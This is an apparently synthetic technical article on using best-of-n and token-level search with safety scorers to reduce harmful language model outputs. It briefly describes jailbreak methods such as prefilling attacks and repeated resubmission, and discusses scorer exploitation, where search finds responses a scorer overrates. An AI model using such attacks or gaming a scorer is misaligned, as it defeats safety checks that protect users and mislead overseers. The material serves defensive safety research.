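# Token-level and sequence-level search for safer language model outputs

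## How searching over outputs can make a model safer

Searching over outputs can lower the rate of harmful text from a language model without changing the model. A program generates several candidates, a second model scores them for safety, and the program keeps one that scores well. The candidates can be whole answers, single words or pieces in between, and much of the research concerns which of these to use. The search happens at inference time, meaning each time someone runs the trained model, so it adds computation to every request.

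### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far (the prefix), the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. This is autoregressive generation. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens:

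$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the base policy, the unmodified model seen as a distribution over responses. The temperature setting controls how the program samples tokens. At temperature 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives the same response to a given prompt every time.

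### What safety training leaves behind

Training chat models to refuse harmful requests lowers the probability of a harmful response but seldom brings it to zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, with no attempt to trick them. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

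An automated judge decided what counted as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then over 10,000 draws per request it would flag 63% of the requests even if every response were harmless. The Olmo figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but some of the 74% may still be false alarms. Even so, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, queried a million times a day, produces about one a day. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

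A jailbreak is a manipulation that raises this probability, sometimes to near certainty. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the model's response ("Step 1: Prepare the content:") and the model continues from there. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 100% success rate for this attack against the 2024 models Claude 3 and 3.5. The attack probably works because refusals start at the beginning of a response, where the attacker has already written something else. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals by the model Qwen2.5 opened with the same words, "I'm sorry, but I".

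Search relies on an attacked model still giving some probability to safe responses, which it usually does. If an attack leaves 20% of the probability on safe responses, eight independent draws will include at least one 83% of the time. If it leaves 0.1%, eight draws will include one less than 1% of the time, and better selection among those eight cannot raise that chance. The probability that the base policy gives to the desired responses is called coverage.

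### The scorer

People are too slow to judge which response is safe for every request, so a learned model, the scorer, does it instead. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The usual training method comes from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds of a person preferring the first summary to the second.

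The scorer approximates the true standard, which is roughly what careful people would say about a response after examining it properly. Those judgments differ somewhat from person to person. In the summarization project, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The scorer adds its own errors, and a search that optimizes the score hard enough will start to find responses that the scorer overrates (scorer exploitation).

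Many systems use a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harmfulness. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combine the two scores as reward minus λ times cost. λ determines how heavily harm counts against an output, and they set it using a small sample of prompts so that the average cost stays within a chosen limit.

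### Whole responses, tokens and segments

Suppose the prompt is "How do I thaw a frozen turkey?" and, for simplicity, that every word is one token and the base policy has only four possible responses. It gives 50% probability to "Leave it on the counter overnight", which could cause food poisoning. It gives 30% to "Leave it in the fridge for three days", 15% to "Leave it on a tray in the fridge for three days" and 5% to "I can't help with that."

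Sequence-level search generates complete responses and chooses among them. The simplest version is best-of-n, which draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 4, it returns the counter answer only if all four draws produce it, which happens about 6% of the time.

Token-level search scores possible next words while the model is writing. Suppose the model has written "Leave it" in advice about storing food, and the next word is either "on" or "in". The scorer must rate "Leave it on", which could continue unsafely with "the counter" or safely with "a tray in the fridge". If the search bans "on", it loses a good answer, but if it allows "on", it must catch the problem one word later, when the choice is between "the" and "a". Myopia means choosing what looks best now while misjudging where it leads. The standard remedy is a value function, which estimates the final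 score of a prefix if the base policy finishes it.

Segment-level search compares short continuations, such as "Leave it on the counter", "Leave it on a tray" and "Leave it in the fridge". The danger is clear by the fifth word, so the program can discard unsafe continuations before generating the rest of those answers.

### The distribution that search aims for

Simply taking the response with the highest score, out of everything the model could possibly write, would be a bad idea. The scorer makes mistakes, and it ignores much of what makes a response good. So researchers usually look for a distribution q that earns a high average score while staying close to the base policy. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

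$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_{y} q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence of q from the base policy is the average, over responses drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under q than under the base policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Stiennon and colleagues penalized KL divergence in training partly because a policy that stays close to the base policy produces outputs like those the reward model was trained on.

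The goal is then to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution, which Chittepu and colleagues derive for their combined score. For any score s it has the same form:

$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, \exp(s(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each complete response keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A large β leaves the base policy almost alone, and a small one pushes nearly all the probability onto the top scores. In the turkey example, with a scorer that gives 0 to the unsafe answer and 1 to everything else:

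| Response | Base policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it on the counter overnight | 50% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| Leave it in the fridge for three days | 30% | 44% | 53% | 59% |
| Leave it on a tray in the fridge for three days | 15% | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| I can't help with that | 5% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Responses with equal scores keep the same relative probabilities, so the plain fridge answer stays twice as likely as the tray answer in every column. The useless refusal becomes more likely by the same factor as the good answers, because a scorer that measures only safety gives them all the same score.

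Nobody can compute q* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Best-of-n approximates q* using only samples. When the scorer has only two grades, best-of-n matches q* exactly for some β. Here, best-of-4 gives the same distribution as q* with β ≈ 0.37. With more grades, the match is usually inexact. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible outputs where best-of-n falls clearly short of the best tradeoff between score and KL divergence until n reaches about 50.

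Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that the KL divergence between best-of-n and q*, divided by the length of the response, shrinks to zero as the response gets longer. The proof assumes a simplified model of language in which each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier ones and the score is a sum over neighbouring pairs. The number of draws also has to grow exponentially with length. At a KL allowance of 0.1 per token, a 100-token response needs about 22,000 draws, so the theorem gives limited assurance about best-of-8.

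Token-level methods try to approximate q* one token at a time. The correct probability for each next token is its base probability multiplied by the average of exp(s/β) over all the ways the base policy might finish the response from there, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the four-response example with β = 0.5, the probability of "on" after "Leave it" should fall from 68% to 42%, and that of "the" after "Leave it on" from 77% to 31%. The reduction is larger for "the" because it resolves the ambiguity left by "on". A real model has far too many continuations to compute the average exactly, so token-level methods have to estimate it. This is why Chittepu and colleagues claim an exact interpretation of λ only for sampling whole responses and call it a heuristic inside token-level decoders.

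### What researchers measure

The main measure of harm is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial prompts that yield a response judged harmful. It depends on the attack, the number of tries the attacker gets and, more than it should, the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a best-of-100 test in which a judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave an ASR of 100%, though some of the responses it counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. ASRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

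A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request or giving a worse answer to it. Refusals can be hard to count because a model can decline without saying so. The classification prompt in *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) separates responses into direct answers, direct refusals, and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without answering the question.

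Helpfulness is how well a response serves the request. Researchers measure it with human raters, another language model acting as judge or a reward model, and often report it as a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a method wins. Measuring similarity to the base output picks up changes that no scorer was designed to detect. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) turn the steered response and the base model's response into vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. High similarity is good only if the base response was fine, so they also report results for safe and unsafe outputs separately.

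A search uses compute and keeps the user waiting. Compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that the model and the scorer perform, often given in trillions (TFLOP). More compute does not always mean a longer wait. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that a system can generate its n responses in parallel, so a larger n barely affects the wait but may require several processors instead of one.

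### A short history

The early methods for steering a frozen model worked token by token. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used gradients from a small classifier to push the model's internal activations toward a wanted attribute. This was slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, measured 3.1 seconds per token for it, against 0.095 for their own method, which uses a smaller language model to rate all possible next tokens at once. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have the attribute. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, favoured tokens to which a model trained on non-toxic comments gave a higher probability than a model trained on toxic ones did. With GPT-2 this cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 52% to 13%, but made the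 text somewhat less fluent. Meanwhile, reward models like those Stiennon and colleagues trained made it practical to rerank whole responses. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, found that people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Dialogue systems soon used safety to choose among responses too. In *LaMDA* (2022), Google's dialogue model drops candidates below a safety threshold and ranks the rest by quality, and in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the agent Sparrow returns the best of eight by a combined score for human preference and rule-following. In 2025 Qiu and colleagues began to use extra inference compute to improve safety, and found that best-of-n improved it more than the existing beam and tree searches did. A year later Chittepu and colleagues also found that best-of-n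 did better than the other inference-time methods they tried, while Einbinder and colleagues reported a token-level filter that kept responses closer to the base model's own than three other decoding methods could.

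## Sampling whole responses and selecting one

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write best-of-n as a three-step algorithm: draw n independent responses from the base policy, score each one, and return the one with the highest score. A single score has a drawback for safety. If it combines helpfulness and harm, as reward minus λ times cost does, a very helpful response can make up for being somewhat harmful. Filter-then-rank keeps the two judgments apart. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, set it out formally:

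1. Draw n responses, as before.
2. Discard every response whose safety score falls below a threshold.
3. Rank the rest with a reward model for helpfulness and return the top one.
4. If nothing is left, abstain.

A refusal passes the filter, but the reward model should score it low, so the program returns a refusal only when no other safe candidate scores higher. In the turkey example, the program would then return a fridge answer whenever it has sampled one.

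### What n buys with a perfect scorer

Suppose the scorer never errs and a fraction u of the base policy's responses to a prompt is unsafe. The draws are independent, so the chance that all n are unsafe is uⁿ. With u = 0.60 and n = 8, that chance is about 1.7%.

It is tempting to measure the average harmful rate over a set of prompts and put that into the formula. The answer is then too optimistic, sometimes wildly so. Take a test set where half the prompts have u = 0.99, because a jailbreak works on them, and half have u = 0.21. The average is still 0.60, but the share of prompts left without a safe candidate looks very different:

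| n | Every prompt at u = 0.60 | Half at 0.99, half at 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 13% | 48% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 46% |
| 64 | about 0 | 26% |
| 256 | about 0 | 3.8% |

Eight draws almost always include a safe response for the easy prompts and almost never do for the hard ones. Reducing the failure rate on the hard half to 1% takes 459 draws per prompt. Raising the average u to the power n never overestimates the failure rate, because the average of uⁿ over prompts is always at least as large. The two are equal only when every prompt has the same u or n is 1.

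Real prompts do differ this much. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful requests. One of their filters, ShieldGemma-2B, rejected 14.24% of single draws, but it rejected all 256 responses to nine of the requests (1.26%). If every request had carried the same 14.24% risk, only about one in six million would have had no passing response after eight draws.

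*The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds a similar split using five random seeds per prompt. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model, while most drew consistent refusals. However, five draws can't reliably distinguish a prompt that rarely gets a safe response from one that never does. A prompt with u = 0.99 gives five unsafe responses 95% of the time.

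The average failure rate falls more slowly when more of the prompts are very hard. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this for repeated attempts at maths problems and repeated jailbreak attempts. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, but the average across problems usually fell only as a power law. They proved that this happens when the distribution of single-attempt success rates follows a power law near zero. The same mathematics applies when "success" means drawing a safe response. If the chance of a safe response is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average failure rate after n draws is 1/(n + 1). That is 11% at n = 8, compared with 0.4% if every prompt had a 0.5 chance of an unsafe response. Halving the 11% takes roughly twice as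 many draws.

Schaeffer and colleagues found an exception in Llama 3 8B. Every harmful request succeeded within the sampling budget, so the model had no such tail of hard cases, and its average curve fell faster than a power law. The shape of the distribution is therefore worth measuring for each model. Their method fits a curve to the per-prompt success rates and uses that fit to predict the average curve. On synthetic data, it needed two to four orders of magnitude less sampling than fitting the averages directly.

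With an imperfect scorer the gains shrink further. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, ran best-of-n on the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench and used a separate classifier to measure how often the returned response was harmful:

| Model | No search | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, base | 66% | 49% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, base | 51% | 32% | 28% | 28% |
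| Llama-3 8B, base | 14% | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

For the first model, the naive formula predicts 0.66 to the eighth power, or 3.6%, which is off by a factor of more than ten. Hard prompts and the scorer probably each account for part of the gap. Between n = 32 and n = 64, the average reward rose from −8.07 to −7.16 but the harmful rate did not change, so the extra samples yielded responses with higher rewards that were no safer. The last row represents four, two, five and four harmful responses, too few to show a trend. Instruction tuning had already eliminated nearly all of that model's harmful responses before the search began.

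### When nothing passes

Plain best-of-n always returns a response, even if every candidate is unsafe, so an attacker can resubmit a prompt until the system returns a harmful one. If each candidate is unsafe with probability u = 0.60 and n = 8, forty submissions yield at least one harmful response 49% of the time, even with a perfect scorer. A perfect filter that abstains when every candidate is unsafe never returns a harmful response.

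The system still has to show the user something, and each of the options has a cost:

- A fixed refusal is cheap and safe. If the prompt was harmless and the filter misjudged it, the result is an over-refusal.
- Returning the rejected candidate with the highest safety score avoids that, but it hands over text that the filter considers unsafe, on exactly the prompts where attacks work best.
- Drawing more candidates helps when the first batch was unlucky. It does little when u is close to 1, so the program needs a cap.
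- Passing the prompt to a different model, or to a person, takes longer. It is the only one of these options that changes the coverage.

A fixed refusal seems the sensible default for most public systems, perhaps after sampling one extra batch of responses. Where a refusal is itself dangerous, as when someone asks about an overdose, a prewritten safe answer that points to help would be better.

Abstention also complicates measurement, because a filter that rejects nearly everything can have a very low harmful rate on the few prompts it lets through. Wachi and colleagues calculate their harmful rate only over prompts where the system returned a candidate, so it has to be reported with the abstention rate.

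### Distance from the base policy

Selecting among more candidates moves the output further from the base policy, and there is a simple limit on how far. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where π⁽ⁿ⁾ is the distribution of responses that best-of-n returns and the logarithm is natural. The limit is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16.

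The formula comes from ranking all possible responses by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If no single response has much probability, the rank v of one draw is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of n draws ranks below v only if all n do, which has probability vⁿ, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at rank v by nvⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under best-of-n, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log v. The average of log v is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

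Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It can be very loose when a few responses have much of the probability. If the base policy gives 50% to its best response, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The same limit applies to the turkey example, since half the probability is on safe answers. The true divergence there is 0.46 for best-of-4 and 0.69 for best-of-16, where the formula allows 1.84. In Beirami and colleagues' tests with Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at around n = 20 for "What is the capital of France?". It should also be loose for prompts that a model refuses in nearly the same words every time. For long, varied answers, where drawing the same text twice is unlikely, the formula is close to exact.

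Staying close to the base model helps to preserve its abilities, but it also preserves the model's unsafe behavior on prompts where an attack succeeds. If 99% of the base model's responses to a prompt are unsafe, any distribution that returns only safe ones must have a divergence from the base model of at least log 100, or about 4.6. Best-of-16 cannot reach that divergence, however good the scorer.

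The same paper gives an upper limit of n/(n + 1) on how often best-of-n beats the base model when the scorer itself is the judge. If n + 1 responses are drawn, with n going to best-of-n and one kept as the base model's answer, each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The limit is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64. The last figure is well above the 68% that WebGPT reached with human judges, so people evidently do not notice much of the improvement that a scorer measures.

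### Softening the choice

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* changes the last step of best-of-n by picking one of the n responses at random, with weights proportional to exp(s/β), where s is the response's score. A β near zero gives ordinary best-of-n. As n grows, the output distribution approaches the ideal distribution q* for the chosen β. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence between the two is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. With eight responses, this bound is 0.17 at β = 0.5 and 1.6 at β = 0.25, so sharper selection needs many more responses for the same guarantee.

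This gives finer control than changing n, but it is a poor way to enforce safety. In the turkey example, q* at β = 0.5 still gives the counter answer 12% of the time, and soft best-of-n approaches that rate, rather than zero, as it draws more responses. This kind of random selection makes more sense after a hard filter, for choosing among the candidates that passed. Its main purpose there is to limit scorer exploitation, which *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) addresses with another variant of best-of-n.

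### Adapting n to the prompt

Drawing a fixed number n of responses wastes draws on easy prompts. An alternative, which Beirami and colleagues analyse as "rewind-and-repeat", is to draw one response at a time and stop at the first that passes a threshold. If a fraction w of responses passes, the method needs 1/w draws on average. Its output distribution is the base policy restricted to passing responses, and its divergence from the base policy is log(1/w).

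Rewind-and-repeat gets more reward than best-of-4 from the same compute. At an average of four draws, it wins 87.5% of comparisons with the base policy, while best-of-4 wins at most 80%. It also diverges further from the base policy (1.39 compared with 0.64), but this seems acceptable for a safety filter because the divergence comes entirely from removing responses that fail.

Adaptive n saves a good deal of compute, but it cannot make up for poor coverage. In the example with two kinds of prompt, stopping at the first safe response, with a cap of eight, cuts the average from 8 draws to 4.5 and leaves the same prompts without an answer. Using the saved draws on the hard prompts by raising the cap to 16 brings the average back to about eight and lowers the failure rate only from 46% to 43%.

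Graded scores provide no natural point at which to stop sampling. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) adapts a stopping rule from the Pandora's Box problem in economics, where each box contains an unknown prize and there is a fee to open it. The method keeps generating responses while the expected improvement over the best one so far outweighs the extra computation, and it learns the distribution of scores as it samples. On two standard collections of prompts, it matched the reward of fixed best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations.

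Drawing responses one at a time is slower than drawing them in parallel. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) uses two rounds for a batch of prompts as a compromise. The first round draws a few responses to each prompt and estimates how that prompt's scores are distributed. Before generating more responses, the program allocates the remaining draws one by one, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain. The second round then generates them all in parallel.

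The paper's simplest example divides 50 draws between two prompts. Each draw has a 95% chance of producing a good response for one prompt and a 5% chance for the other. With an even split, an average of 1.72 prompts get at least one good response. Drawing ten responses for each prompt, then using the other 30 draws on whichever prompt has no good response yet, raises the average to 1.87. Across 12 pairs of language model and reward model, the full method beat an even split of the same budget and was competitive with even splits that used 20% more draws.

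AdaBoN maximizes the total reward of the batch, which can conflict with safety. If each response to a prompt has a 99% chance of being unsafe (u = 0.99), ten exploratory draws contain no safe response 90% of the time. AdaBoN would then estimate little gain from drawing more and would probably allocate its remaining draws to other prompts. A version designed for safety would need to respond to repeated failures by drawing more responses or abstaining early.

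All of these methods also rely on the score to determine when more sampling is worthwhile. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows a case where the score keeps rising with n while accuracy peaks and then falls. Choosing the maximum n therefore requires a measure of quality other than the score. Wachi and colleagues likewise found that, with one of their two reward models, filter-then-rank returned harmful responses more often when n was larger.

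### Training a model for best-of-n

If a system will always return the best of several responses, its developers can train the model for that selection step. Ordinary preference training improves the average response, but best-of-n needs only one good response among the n it samples. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *InfAlign* that the usual training procedure can still find the best model for a given search method if the developer first transforms the reward suitably.

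The method first replaces each raw score with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1, among 100 responses from the base model to the same prompt. It then passes the rank v through an exponential function such as e¹⁰ᵛ, which gives a response at the 99th percentile 134 times the score of one at the median. Training then proceeds as usual on the transformed score. For best-of-4, this raised win rates by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summarization, compared with the best earlier methods. The judge was a larger reward model that matches human preferences about 77% of the time.

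The safety experiment trains for worst-of-n instead of best-of-n, because an attacker can resubmit a request and keep the most harmful answer. The training uses an exponential that puts the weight on the lowest-ranked responses, and it improved the worst-of-n win rate on harmlessness by up to 5%. The two goals conflict, because training only for best-of-n does little to discourage occasional terrible responses that the scorer is expected to discard. If someone later runs the model without the search, those responses reach the user.

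Ranking responses to the same prompt against each other is also a poor way to filter for safety, because if a jailbreak succeeds and all 100 sampled responses are harmful, the least harmful one still ranks first. The filter should judge each response against an absolute standard, even if helpfulness can be scored relative to the other responses.

### Strengths and limits in practice

Much of the appeal of best-of-n is practical. The scorer scores finished responses, which most reward models are trained on, so it can account for whether a worrying opening leads to a warning or to instructions. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from the base model, so the search does not garble the text, as methods that interfere with individual tokens can. Best-of-n never makes any response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. It needs no access to the model's weights or probabilities,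 so a developer can use it with a commercial model that returns only text. The developer can also change the scorer without retraining the model. The candidates are independent, so they can all be generated at once.

Sun and colleagues put the practical number of responses to sample per prompt, n, between 4 and 128. They cite estimates that matching the best training methods may require 1,000 to 60,000 responses, which would occupy dozens or hundreds of processors for a single prompt.

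The most serious limit is coverage, which Huang and colleagues measure by how much more probable the desired responses are under a better policy than under the base policy. If the base policy gives an unsafe response with probability u, a policy that keeps only the safe responses, in their original proportions, makes each one 1/(1 − u) times as probable. This ratio is also the average number of draws needed to find one safe response, and it is 100 when u = 0.99. Huang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect scorer, the worst-case shortfall from the better policy grows with this ratio for any method that only samples and scores responses.

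Coverage tends to fall as responses get longer. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing something unsafe, 36% of 20-sentence responses are entirely safe, but only 5% of 60-sentence responses are. A set of eight 60-sentence responses includes an entirely safe one only 31% of the time. Nearly every sentence in those responses is safe, but best-of-n cannot combine the good parts of different candidates.

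Best-of-n also can't show the user any text until it has generated and scored every response, whereas chat services usually display text as the model writes it. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer to appear, plus the time for scoring.

Finally, best-of-n completes candidates that have no chance of being selected. Sun and colleagues give the example of a request for help with hacking into someone's bank account. One response begins "Never, ever do this" and another "Hackers usually begin the process by identifying...". A reader can guess after one line which will score higher, yet best-of-n generates both in full. Stopping the second one early would save computation, but only if the scorer can evaluate unfinished responses.

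## Scoring an unfinished response

Choosing tokens or segments one at a time requires scoring unfinished text. The same prefix can lead to safe and unsafe responses, so its score has to summarize many possible endings.

### The value function and the exact next-token rule

For a scorer with two grades, Einbinder and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the probability that the response ends up safe if the base policy writes the rest:

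$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r(x, y) \mid x, y_{\le t} \,\right] = P_{\pi}\left( r(x, y) = 1 \mid x, y_{\le t} \right)$$

Here r is 1 if the finished response is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Before the first token, V is the base policy's chance of answering the prompt safely, and after the last token it equals r. In between, the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. So the value stays the same on average as the base policy writes, though a single token can raise or lower it by changing the chance of a safe ending.

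The value function is closely related to the ideal distribution q*, which multiplies each complete response's base probability by exp(s/β). To draw from q* one token at a time, a program needs the probability of each next token under q*. That is the total q* probability of all responses that begin with the prefix plus the new token, divided by the total for all responses that begin with the prefix alone. Z(x) and the probability of the shared prefix appear in both totals and cancel, which leaves

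$$q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{W(x, y_{\le t})}{W(x, y_{<t})}, \qquad W(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ e^{s(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{\le t} \right]$$

Each token's weight is its base probability times W, and the denominator only rescales the weights to sum to one. If we multiply the resulting token probabilities across a whole response, the W terms cancel in pairs and the product is exactly q*.

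With a safe/unsafe scorer, W equals 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1)V, so the program needs only the value function V. As β approaches zero, the probability of an unsafe response goes to zero, and each token's weight becomes its base probability times V. By Bayes' rule, these weights give the base policy conditioned on a safe ending.

A program has to estimate W and V because the number of terms in the sums grows exponentially with the length of the response, as Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response with 20 tokens remaining has 10¹⁰⁰ possible completions, and the rule needs a separate sum for every candidate next token.

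### A two-step example

Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic fumes when mixed. The first token of the response is either X, "Gently", with probability 0.7, or Y, "Poisonous", with probability 0.3. The second token determines whether the response is safe. "Gently" is usually followed by "mix", so responses that start with X are safe only 20% of the time. "Poisonous" usually begins a warning, so responses that start with Y are safe 90% of the time. The base policy therefore produces a safe response 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41% of the time.

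| Rule for the first token | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70% | 30% |
| Exact conditioning on a safe ending | 34% | 66% |
| Masking only tokens that are themselves unsafe | 70% | 30% |
| Weighting by a score for surface wording | 84% | 16% |

Exact conditioning gives X a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and Y a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.41, gives probabilities of 34% for X and 66% for Y.

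Masking does not change the first step, because neither "Gently" nor "Poisonous" is harmful on its own. At the second step it removes the unsafe tokens and rescales the rest. Every response is then safe, but the safe responses no longer have the same relative probabilities as under the base policy. Those that begin with X rise from 14% to 70%, while those that begin with Y rise only from 27% to 30%. The KL divergence from the base policy is 1.16, although removing every unsafe response requires only 0.89.

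This distortion also makes the output less safe when the mask is imperfect. If the mask misses one in ten unsafe second tokens, 20% of responses are harmful. Drawing whole responses until one passes the same mask would lower this to 13%. Masking does worse because it keeps most of the probability on the branch where unsafe endings are common.

A scorer that judges surface wording could do even more damage. Suppose it gives "Gently" 0.9 because the word sounds harmless, and "Poisonous" 0.4 because it sounds alarming. Weighting by those scores raises the probability of X to 84%. If the base policy then writes the rest, only 31% of responses are safe, a lower share than without search.

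Myopia therefore has two sources. One is a scorer that rates the words so far without accounting for what may follow, which a better prefix scorer fixes. The other is local renormalization, in which the program rescales the probabilities of the surviving tokens to sum to one at each step. When most continuations of X are unsafe, their probability goes to the few safe continuations of X instead of to Y, even if the checker never misjudges a token. To prevent this, the program has to adjust the first token's weight for the unsafe continuations that will be removed later, or move probability between branches afterwards.

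Many token-level decoders substitute exp(V/β) for W. Einbinder and colleagues show that this substitute solves a related problem, where each step separately trades the next token's expected value against its KL divergence. The two rules are similar when steering is mild. At β = 0.5, the exact rule gives X 44% and the substitute gives 37%. At β = 0.25, they give 36% and 12%. As β shrinks further, the exact rule levels off at 34% and the substitute goes to zero, so strong steering with the substitute eliminates the good answers that begin with "Gently".

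### Reusing a full-response reward model

The easiest way to score a prefix is to run an ordinary reward model on the unfinished text. ARGS, a decoding method that Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced in 2024, does this for each candidate next token.

Rashid and colleagues prove that the usual training does not guarantee sensible scores for prefixes. The training loss depends only on differences between the scores of finished responses, so two reward models that agree on every finished response have the same loss even if they disagree completely on prefixes. In their extreme example, a model gives zero to every prefix and the correct score to the complete response. A decoder that used this model would follow the base policy until the last token.

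Real reward models are not that bad, because a neural network carries over some of what it has learned about finished text. But they seem to score a partial response as if it ended there. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tracks a reward model's score sentence by sentence through an explanation of statistical variance. The score fell by 6.13 at a sentence that introduced the formula and ended in a colon, then rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the response began to define the symbols. An answer that stopped at the colon would be poor, but the colon is weak evidence of how good the finished answer will be, so a value function's estimate would hardly have changed. A safety scorer could make the same mistake with a response that describes a danger before warning against it.

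### Passing the final label down to prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose a method called PARGS, which trains the model directly on prefixes. They take pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other, cut both after the same number of tokens, and train the model to give the preferred response's prefix a higher score. People compared only the full responses, so each prefix takes the label of the response it came from.

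With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores gives the log odds that a response beginning with one prefix beats a response beginning with the other. A search needs this kind of forecast, but this one is about the responses in the preference dataset, which another model may have written. The scores also don't combine into a single target distribution. In the exact rule, the W terms cancel from one token to the next, whereas in PARGS each prefix length has its own ideal distribution, and the next-token probabilities come from the ratio of two different distributions. Rashid and colleagues accept this to get a rule that a program can compute.

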